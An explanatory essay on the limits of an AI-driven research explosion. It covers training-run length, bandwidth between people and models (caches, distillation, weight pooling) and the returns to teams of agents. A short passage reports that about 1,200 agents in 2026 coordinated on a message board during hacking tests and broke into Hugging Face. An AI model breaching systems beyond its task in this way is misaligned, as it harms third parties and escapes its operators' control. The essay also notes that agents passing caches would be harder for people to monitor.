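Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training runs had become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. An intelligence explosion would need the opposite trend. The following examples come from a larger table by Epoch AI:

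| Model | Published | Training time | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |

Training times for these models stopped increasing in 2023, at about three months. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the extra compute came entirely from more and better chips. A few systems trained for much longer, including the language model Falcon-180B (180 days) and the game-playing system OpenAI Five (296 days).

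There is an economic argument against very long runs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and the developer has to finish by a fixed date. A run of length *L* then achieves an effective amount of training proportional to

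L e^(−gL)

A longer run adds computing time but means starting with worse methods. The best length is 1/*g*, where *g* is the combined exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar. In its later estimate, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. That makes *g* about 1.4 per year, so the best length is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. If runs kept getting 1.4 times as long each year, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

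Faster progress would make the best training run shorter. Davidson's simulation starts with algorithmic efficiency doubling every month, and at that rate the formula gives a best length of about six weeks. A developer would then have good reason to abandon 100-day runs, which supports Davidson's assumption that runs would shorten as progress sped up. But if automation arrived suddenly, the first model able to do the work might still come from a long run.

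The formula does not describe how developers have behaved. Across 95 past runs, the average run used a type of chip that was about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing per dollar compared with the best available. Developers who used better chips did not consistently choose shorter or longer runs. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few extra months often brings no better hardware. Companies also keep their chips after a run ends, but the formula counts only their use during that run. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that advances were too unpredictable to plan around.

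The longest of those 95 runs took six months, so a limit of about nine months remains plausible, but many other explanations would fit the same data. Developers seem to weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. That might keep runs well short of nine months, so the date when the trend meets the limit may matter little in practice.

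### Updating instead of retraining

Developers could avoid much of the wait by improving models they already have. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* points out that they regularly save a model's weights during training and can resume from there even after improving the learning method. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, with some engineering effort. Some improvements are harder to add later. The old weights may not fit a network with a different architecture. Better training data can help as soon as it arrives, but the model has already learned from the worse data.

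OpenAI made a great deal of progress from 2023 to 2025 without much better pretraining. In November 2026, it published a measure of how well 13 of its base models predict data from its own codebase, which they had not seen in training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, are very similar. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the base model, including the shift to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI may still have changed base models during that time, since a new one could have been cheaper to run while predicting no better.

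Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little test data. If the change is real, the scores alone cannot show whether OpenAI was running out of gains from further training or had simply found better ways to pretrain.

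Whether updating can replace retraining depends on how much it can improve a single base model. Suppose a new base model arrives every 180 days and doubles capability, while updates can improve any one base model by at most 50%. In the long run, capability still doubles every 180 days. Updates speed up this growth only if the updated models help produce better base models or produce them sooner. If they shortened the round to 120 days, for example, yearly growth would rise from about fourfold to about eightfold.

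## How fast people and machines can share knowledge

A discovery speeds up research only after it reaches a person or machine that can use it. People pass on most of what they know by talking and writing, and Sotala expected digital minds to share knowledge faster by sending far more information at once. Developers can now move a model's weights between machines about ten billion times as fast as a person can speak. Most of that speed does not yet help working copies of a model share their findings.

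### Bandwidth, delay and understanding

Communication bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass from one mind or machine to another per second, usually measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 5 bits can pick out one of 32. Even a long message carries little information if it is predictable.

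Delay is the time before the information arrives. A lorry that carries 1,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each on a ten-hour journey moves about 4.4 trillion bits per second. That is about 11 times the bandwidth of a 400-gigabit network link, but nothing arrives for ten hours. Scientific journals may also take months to publish a result that takes minutes to read.

People can take in information without understanding it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) describes a 1989 experiment in which listeners could still remember recorded series of numbers and letters at nearly twice the normal speed, but understood less of a formal lecture with any increase in speed.

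### How fast people communicate

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) made the broadest measurement of how fast speech conveys information. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading versions of the same 15 short texts aloud. For each language, they calculated the information in a syllable from how hard it is to predict given the one before it in the same word. The average syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. People speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, so every language was fairly close to the average of 39 bits per second.

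This method ignores much of what a listener can predict. Someone who hears "once upon a" knows that "time" comes next, but the calculation still counts it as new information.

Zheng and Meister (2024) use a stricter count in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They count English as about 1 bit per character, based on Claude Shannon's work from 1951, because readers can guess so much from context. They also count only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that includes which key is hit but not how hard, since force doesn't change the text. Across many activities, they find that people take in or produce about 10 bits per second.

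| Activity | Bits per second | What counts as information |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud, 17 languages | 39 | each syllable, given the one before it in the word |
| Reading English silently | 28–45 | each character, at 1 bit |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 | the order of the 52 cards |
| Listening to an English presentation | 13 | each character, at 1 bit |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 | the arrangement of the cube |
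| Typing English | 10 | each character, at 1 bit |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | each digit, at 1 bit |

Much of the variation comes from the method of counting. Brysbaert combined 77 studies of reading aloud and found an average of 183 words a minute in English. At five characters per word and 1 bit per character, that is 15 bits per second, compared with 39 on the syllable count. The range for silent reading is probably too high as well, because Zheng and Meister calculated it from how many letters the eye takes in at each pause. Brysbaert also combined 190 studies of silent reading and found an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second.

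The mind seems to limit how fast people share knowledge more than the voice or the eyes do. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, listeners understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, which is close to the speed of silent reading. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink should connect brains to computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with such a connection, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) similarly suggests that a wider channel may not help people form their next thought any sooner.

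The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the findings for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Those higher rates would matter less for research, since explaining a discovery is almost always a conscious task.

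Writing partly compensates for these low rates because a million people can read the same textbook at once. The main limit is then how much each reader can take in.

### Four channels between AI systems

AI systems can share knowledge through text, distillation, internal states or weights. These methods differ greatly in how much information they can carry, even for a fairly small model such as Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. The sizes below assume 16 bits for each weight or number in an internal state. A token is a word or piece of a word.

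| Channel | One message | Maximum size | How long the receiver keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | one token | about 17 bits | while the text remains in use |
| Distillation | the probabilities for one token | about 2.4 million bits | permanently, after training |
| Internal state | the stored numbers for one token | about 1.2 million bits | while the state remains in use |
| Weights | the whole model | about 130 billion bits | permanently |

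The text figure comes from the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, since identifying one takes about 17 bits. The distillation figure allows 16 bits for the probability of each token in that vocabulary. Copies that exchange text also have to write it one token at a time.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text, but the teacher's probabilities contain much more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed "softening" these probabilities first, as *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes. If zᵢ is the teacher's score for answer *i*, its softened probability is proportional to

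e^(zᵢ/T)

A larger T spreads the probabilities out. Suppose the teacher model is given a photograph and assigns scores of 6 to "husky", 3 to "wolf" and 0 to "teapot". With T at 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. With T at 3, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which gives the student a much stronger signal that huskies look more like wolves than like teapots.

The student can have a completely different internal design from the teacher, because it only has to match the teacher's outputs. But it learns only what those outputs show on the examples the developer chose, and training it takes time.

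### Hinton's argument for pooling weights

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) compares human teaching to distillation. A person's knowledge depends on the particular neurons in their brain, so nobody can copy the connections into another brain. Students have to imitate what a teacher says and does, which is slow. The blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) attributes to Hinton an estimate of about 100 bits per sentence. This agrees with Shannon's figure of about one bit per letter, since a sentence of 20 five-letter words has 100 letters.

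Identical digital models can pool what they learn directly:

1. A developer loads the same weights onto many machines.
2. Each copy processes different data and calculates how its weights should change.
3. The copies average their changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, so they are all identical again.

If w is a weight and Δᵢ is the change that copy *i* calculates for it, then with N copies

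new w = old w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

When copies of a model share what they have learned, each benefits from data that only the others processed. In an interview quoted on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they share.

Developers already train large models this way, and Hinton considers it the reason that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. "Thousands of times" is about right for the amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read at Brysbaert's average speed for 12 hours a day would read about 3 billion words in 50 years, less than 1/3,000 of that amount. However, people seem to learn more from each word, so the difference in knowledge is smaller than the difference in reading.

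The gap between machines and speech is even larger when a developer sends a whole model. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 20 seconds. A person speaking at 39 bits per second would need about 6,500 years to convey the same amount.

### Weights are not units of knowledge

That comparison greatly overstates the advantage, because the number of weights in a network doesn't measure how much knowledge it holds. *Data-free parameter pruning* describes how to remove weights from a trained network when two sets do almost the same job, so a file of weights can be much larger than it needs to be.

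Zheng and Meister find a similar gap in the brain. Specifying the strength of each of its roughly 10^14 connections would take about 50 terabytes, but a person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Adding the whole genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the storage. If the same ratio applied to a model's weights, the 6,500 years of talking would shrink to about eight months. Nobody knows whether it does, but the estimate depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

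Researchers also don't need to send everything they know. Two engineers who work on the same system already share most of the background, so one can describe a useful change to the other in a few sentences. Sending a trillion weights to convey the same change would be wasteful, even if it took only 20 seconds.

Comparing how fast people and models take in text gives a more realistic ratio. A person who reads 238 words a minute reads about five tokens a second. A model that processes 5,000 tokens a second would be about a thousand times faster. That advantage is still very large, but it is ten million times smaller than the ratio between the network link and speech.

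Weights have a stronger advantage for knowledge that people cannot put into words, such as a chemist's sense of when to stop a reaction. If a model has learned such a skill, it is stored in the weights even if no one can describe it.

### Passing internal states

Language models can share more than text, without any change to their weights, by passing on their temporary internal state. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers for each token at every layer, and it uses this key-value cache to choose the next token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on the model's later output depending on the cache and not on the original words. If a developer joins agent A's cache to agent B's and adjusts the positions recorded in it, B can continue from A's work without a written message.

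Copies of the same model can use one another's caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, but different models generally need some form of translation. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) uses pairs of models whose caches have the same shape. Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, and each layer stores 8 groups of 128 numbers for a token's keys and as many for its values. Both caches therefore hold 73,728 numbers per token in the same arrangement, so one model's cache fits into the other without a translator.

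*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) tests a more general method, in which a small neural network converts one model's cache into a form another can use and then merges the two caches. Average accuracy was 6.4–14.2% higher than for single models and about 3.1–5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text. The method was on average 2.5 times as fast as text exchange, because the first model didn't have to write anything.

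These gains are modest compared with the increase in bandwidth. A cache entry can be about 70,000 times as large as a token of text, but most of the extra numbers evidently do not improve the answer. Both models also received the same question, so the test mainly measured whether two interpretations were better than one. This differs from a researcher reporting a discovery, who knows something that the others do not.

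*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) addresses this second situation, where each model has different evidence. Earlier methods for translating caches assumed that the models shared some content. According to the paper, multi-agent systems in practical use still coordinate only through natural language.

*KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a method like Cache-to-Cache can need a separate translator for each pair of models. If each direction needed its own translator, ten models would require 90. The paper proposes a shared mixture of translators. Exchanging caches would also make it harder for people to check what agents send each other, because people cannot read a cache as they can read a message.

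Passing a cache between identical copies of a model saves time but adds no information beyond what is in the full transcript. The same weights produce essentially the same cache from the same text, so the receiver can rebuild the cache by processing the transcript. A 10,000-token report takes at most about 170,000 bits as text and about 12 billion as a Qwen3-8B cache. Sending that cache over a 400-gigabit link takes 0.03 seconds, and the receiver then doesn't have to process the report.

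### Training across distant data centres

Hinton's method of pooling weight changes normally requires very fast connections, because the copies exchange their changes after every training step. If a step takes two seconds and the exchange takes 20, the machines spend 91% of their time waiting. This falls to 2% if each copy takes 500 steps on its own between exchanges.

Google researchers introduced a training method called DiLoCo in 2023. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) summarises DiLoCo's first tests, on models with 60 million to 400 million weights. The method cut data exchange by about a factor of ten and learned faster than the centralised method it was compared with. A later project, Photon, trained models with up to 7 billion weights at as many as five sites on different continents. The models learned as well as they would have in one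 place, and sometimes better, though each site had only one or two chips.

A more recent version appeared in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over 2- to 5-gigabit connections. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data centre. If one site failed, the others could keep training.

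Sending that whole model once at 16 bits per weight would take 38 to 96 seconds over such a connection. Sending a trillion weights at 8 bits each would take 27 to 67 minutes, which is far too slow to do after every training step but easily fast enough to do a few times a day.

So copies can pool what they learn even over fairly slow links. But in these experiments they all start from the same weights, train towards the same goal and synchronise regularly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the last condition by letting the copies agree only approximately. This reduces waiting, and the results range from comparable with DiLoCo's to nearly identical. The method still has to limit disagreement between the copies, because there is a trade-off between using the chips fully and keeping training stable.

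### Why merging can fail

Two networks can do the same job with their internal parts in a different order. In the table, x and y are the inputs to two tiny networks, and h₁ and h₂ are the intermediate values they calculate.

| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | h₁ − h₂ = x − y |
| B | y | x | h₂ − h₁ = x − y |
| Average of A and B | (x + y)/2 | (x + y)/2 | 0 |

Both networks subtract y from x perfectly. Averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0, because the weights leading to the output cancel out.

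Copies that start from the same weights avoid this problem at first, because each part has the same role in every copy. This is why Hinton specifies identical models in his argument. Developers can often average several versions of a model after training them separately for a short time, but the longer the copies train apart, the more their parts can take on different roles.

Averaging can also dilute a rare discovery. Suppose one copy out of 1,000 learns something useful by increasing a weight by 0.5, while the other 999 leave that weight alone. The average change is 0.0005. Adding the changes instead would preserve the full 0.5, but if all 1,000 copies had learned the same thing, the weight would rise by 500. Ordinary training deals with this by taking many small steps, which is slow.

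When merging fails, a developer can still use distillation, which trains one new model on the outputs of all the separately trained models, whatever their internal arrangement. This requires another period of training, and the new model may not have the capacity for everything the original models learned.

### Can working copies share a discovery instantly?

Suppose one of 10,000 copies of a model finds a better way to select training data. The weights of working copies usually stay fixed, so copying them would not pass the discovery on. It exists only in the text that one copy has read and written, and in the cache for that text.

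The quickest solution is for the copy to write a note. The other copies can read 500 words in a fraction of a second, while a person needs about two minutes. But the note helps a copy only while the note is in that copy's context window, the limited amount of text a model can use at once. The developer's software has to supply the note again for each new task.

If all 10,000 copies wrote one such 500-word note a day, they would produce 5 million words, or about 6.5 million tokens. A context window of a million tokens would hold less than a sixth of that, so the copies would need a way to find the notes that mattered. A person would need about 350 hours to read one day's output.

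Notes convey facts better than they convey skills. A copy of a model can read that a certain kind of result is often misleading and still fail to recognise the next example. To pass on the skill, the developer can collect records of successful work, train the model further on them for days or weeks, and load the new weights onto every machine.

Sharing a discovery between AI systems can therefore take seconds or weeks, depending on whether they need to know a fact or acquire a skill. This is much faster than human research in both cases, but only the first is close to instant. (Whether better communication makes large teams more productive is a matter for the next section.)

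### Learning while working

Copies of a model could share skills sooner if they could update their weights while they work. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning this way without losing old abilities. The main obstacle is that the same weights hold many skills, so training a model on a new subject can change weights it needs for other subjects and make it worse at them.

Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional weights. If the additions were 1% of the size of the trillion-weight model, they would cross a 400-gigabit link in a fifth of a second. Two separately trained sets could still interfere with each other when combined.

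Learning during work also takes more computation, because calculating how to change the weights requires about three times as much as processing the same text. A record of ongoing research contains false leads as well as discoveries, so the system would need to select what was worth learning before updating every copy.

Standard transformers still keep their weights fixed while they process text. In an article by the software company Workday, Hinton says they lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly to store recent history, as he believes the brain's do. A cache partly serves this purpose, but it grows with the length of the text and does not turn experience into a lasting skill.

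Continual learning would also make the copies less alike. If 10,000 copies each learned from different work, the developer would have to decide how often to merge what they had learned. Merging every few minutes would keep the copies similar enough to average, but it would require fast connections and could dilute unusual findings. After months of learning separately, the copies might be too different to merge and would then have to share knowledge through text or distillation.

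## Dividing research among many copies

Copies of a model can share a discovery in seconds, but 10,000 copies may not discover 10,000 times as much as one. They need enough different things to work on, and some will have to wait for others to finish.

### Brooks's law

Human teams have the same problem. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that putting more people on a late software project delays it further. Existing staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

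If each of n people may need to talk to every other, they have n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Ten people have 45, 100 have 4,950, and 10,000 have about 50 million. If all communication goes through a coordinator, each worker needs only one link, but the whole team may have to wait for the coordinator.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect in AI agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, though this doesn't measure the quality of the work. They also tried a structure based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which a coordinator directs specialists. It performed about as well as other agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

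Duplication causes a separate loss. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one, whereas a business can double its output by doing the same things twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he also argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements, one after another.

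### Estimates of λ

The exponent λ in the growth equation combines these losses, and estimates of it differ widely. Forethought's follow-up paper uses a central value of 0.6. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average for three areas of AI research in a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. A value above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast.

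Historical data do not easily settle the question, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to the fishing-out effect β. The two pairs of values below fit the same steady history but predict different futures. Both start from the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues assume.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.60, β = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Effect of ten times as many researchers | 25 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
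| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 89% |
| Time until progress is ten times as fast | about 1.5 years | about 3 years |

Trammell suggests a more direct test, giving the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger groups of agents. If every group starts from the same point and aims for the same result, the ideas are equally hard for each group to find. Under the growth equation, the time a group needs is then proportional to 1/L^λ, where L is the size of the group.

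*Agensh* (2026) comes close to such a test, although its agents reproduced existing software rather than doing research. When reproducing pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which implies a λ of roughly 0.4. This estimate is very crude because the checkpoints were half an hour apart. The gains shrank as the teams grew. After six hours, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 agents passed 55%.

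Trammell doubts that any fixed λ can describe an enormous workforce. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research workforce or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide its work and combine the results. If current methods can use only 10,000 copies, running a million would add nothing, whereas a fixed λ of 0.6 implies that progress would be 16 times as fast.

He expects automation to raise this ceiling a great deal at first, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. After that, the feedback loop depends on how quickly the ceiling keeps rising:

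- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard model still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies to AI. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

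### More researchers or faster ones

One researcher who thinks ten times as fast does as much thinking in a day as ten ordinary researchers, but how much each option achieves depends on the work. In the table below, every step or idea takes an ordinary researcher one day, and each researcher works on one at a time.

| Work | Ten researchers at normal speed | One researcher at ten times the speed |
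|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, each depending on the last, all thinking | 20 days | 2 days |
| 20 such steps, each half thinking and half experiment | 20 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 separate ideas, all thinking | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 separate ideas, each half thinking and half experiment | 100 days | 550 days |

On a chain of dependent steps, one researcher working ten times as fast easily beats ten working at normal speed, because nine of the ten cannot help. If half of each step is an experiment that takes a fixed time, the advantage shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. On a broad search, the fast researcher ties with the ten if the work is all thinking, but loses badly if each idea needs an experiment. The fast researcher could catch up by running several experiments at once, given enough compute. But ten people might have ideas that would never occur to one, however fast.

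Davidson and Houlden include this difference in their simulation. They suppose that AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The pace of progress is proportional to

(speed × number^λ)^0.5

where λ is 0.6 and the outer exponent allows for the part of research that depends on experiments. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while the same number thinking 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Both changes together give a 15-fold increase. If the whole 900-fold increase in thinking came from extra copies, progress would be only about eight times as fast, compared with 30 times if it all came from speed.

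An estimate of how many "researcher equivalents" a company can run is incomplete without their speed. A million copies at human speed could achieve much less than 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed, unless the work is a broad search.

### Teams of agents at equal compute

Researchers have tested whether teams of agents do better than single agents, but many of the tests gave the teams more computing power. Five agents that debate for two rounds produce ten answers, and each agent reads the other four agents' first answers before giving its second. If an answer takes as many tokens as the question, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate attempts by one agent.

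In the nine studies reviewed in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), teams beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine the results, for example by majority vote. One of the studies tested 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five agents 74.7%. The vote used the agents' answers from before the debate, so debating lowered the average accuracy.

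Debate among agents can spread mistakes as well as correct them. If each round corrects a wrong agent with probability f and misleads a right one with probability m, accuracy moves towards f/(f + m). With f at 30% and m at 10%, that limit is 75%, so debate would raise the accuracy of agents that start at 60% but lower it for agents that start at 90%.

Communication also limits how much a team can learn. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) bases its argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the original material. An agent that reads another agent's summary is therefore at a disadvantage to one that has read everything and uses it well. On questions that required combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams given the same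 number of thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text.

Real research suits teams better in one respect, because each member can run a different experiment and gather evidence the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate with the evidence divided among the agents. The debating agents did better than a group that only voted, which used less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four choices. The experiment used one openly available model, and stronger models may be better at recognising which facts the other agents need.

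The broadest comparison of agent teams with single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with roughly equal computing budgets for both. The table gives the average result for each type of team relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
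|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial task divides naturally. One agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news and a third examines its operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looks up a recipe, arranges the ingredients and makes the object. Teams split this work into separate jobs, including checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

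Across all the tasks, the average gain from using a team was about zero. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of reasoning turns. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That would make teams less useful on any given task as models improve, but the pattern is uncertain because it comes from only six benchmarks.

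These results are weak evidence about long research projects. The average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt, so teams had very few left for the task after communicating. The largest teams had nine agents, and the models were from 2025. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a later experiment in which teams again had no clear advantage, even with two to three times as much computing.

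Longer tasks give more mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four discovery tasks, with a 21% better score on one. It didn't help on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that its largest teams were never the best, and that on one biology task the two smallest beat the standard team of nine. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could run several experiments at once spent their time fixing coordination failures and did worse than when they ran experiments one at a time. Better models may overcome this last problem, which is a lack of skill.

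*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the strongest case for dividing the work, a system that completed a million steps without an error by treating each step as a separate small task. Dividing a chain of steps this way does not make it run in parallel, but no agent has to keep track of everything that came before.

### When every researcher is a copy

Copies of one model have no trouble understanding each other, and they can organise themselves without instructions. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

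Copies are likely to have the same ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment where agents tried to improve a program for reading XML, a common data format. An adviser agent proposed a different task for each of three workers, but the researchers didn't pass its instructions to them. All three workers then wrote code for the same feature, and none improved the score. Later, two of them submitted files that were identical except for the name of one label. Similar duplication occurred in both repeat runs.

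Kim and colleagues measured the similarity of agents' work on many tasks. Agents that never communicated scored 0.48, where 1 means identical, while those that debated scored 0.50. Communication therefore cannot explain most of the similarity. Some similarity is expected because the agents had the same task, but they also shared a model and its tendencies.

Shared mistakes limit what extra copies can achieve. Suppose each copy fails at a problem 20% of the time, and correct solutions are easy to recognise. If the failures are independent, five copies all fail only 0.03% of the time. If 30% of the failures come from something all the copies get wrong, the failure rate can't fall below 6%, however many copies there are. The same limit applies to research ideas that no copy would think of. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one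 Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it.

Mixing different models has not helped much so far. A weaker model may add new ideas, but it also makes more mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

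Giving copies different jobs has worked better. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that worked alone, shared their experience, or shared it and had specialised roles, as they tried to speed up low-level code for AI chips. Sharing with roles produced the fastest code in all seven comparisons. Running times were up to 27.5% shorter than with agents working alone and up to 33.9% shorter than with sharing but no roles, so sharing without roles must have been worse than working alone in at least one comparison. According to the paper, sharing everything can make agents settle on one approach too early.

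Agents can also get stuck on their earlier ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, teams that communicated still stopped improving as their sessions grew longer, and 30 more proposals per agent improved results by only 1.4%. Teams that periodically discarded their sessions and started over did better. On one task, they finished 15% ahead of agents working in parallel without communication.

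Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to change than a brain. Developers could train each copy on different material or let it learn from different work, although this would make the copies harder to merge.

### One project or the whole economy

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could outpace everyone else. Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of many small contributions, which people and companies trade across the economy. Since no project makes more than a small share of them, he thought one that relied on its own ideas would fall behind. In his view, AI might speed up growth everywhere without putting any one group far ahead. Yudkowsky argued that a project whose AI could redesign itself would need little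 from outside and could improve faster than the rest of the world.

*New report* announced Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the returns to intelligence as a successor to the debate. In the paper, Yudkowsky takes the growth of human ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain size became more valuable over time, presumably because the wiring improved. If the same holds for AI, better designs would make additional computing more useful to a single project. However, evolution selects for survival and reproduction, so this is indirect evidence about research. Yudkowsky also uses the word "agency" to cover well-coordinated groups, so a company running a million copies could count as the single project.

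AI research so far seems to have progressed much as Hanson described. The NanoGPT speedrun advanced mostly through small gains, averaging about 4% per record, and its best idea, Muon, spread to other developers. Knowledge also spreads quickly between organisations. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months.

A single company with millions of automated researchers could make thousands of small improvements and combine them without negotiating with anyone. Trammell notes that AI models, unlike employees, will presumably not leave to found competitors, so ideas would have one less way to spread between companies.

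The experiments with copies suggest that such a company's researchers could still keep proposing the same ideas. If they did, the company would benefit from outsiders who used different models and methods, as Hanson expected. Specialised roles and fresh starts reduce this repetition, but nobody has shown that they can replace the variety of a whole economy.

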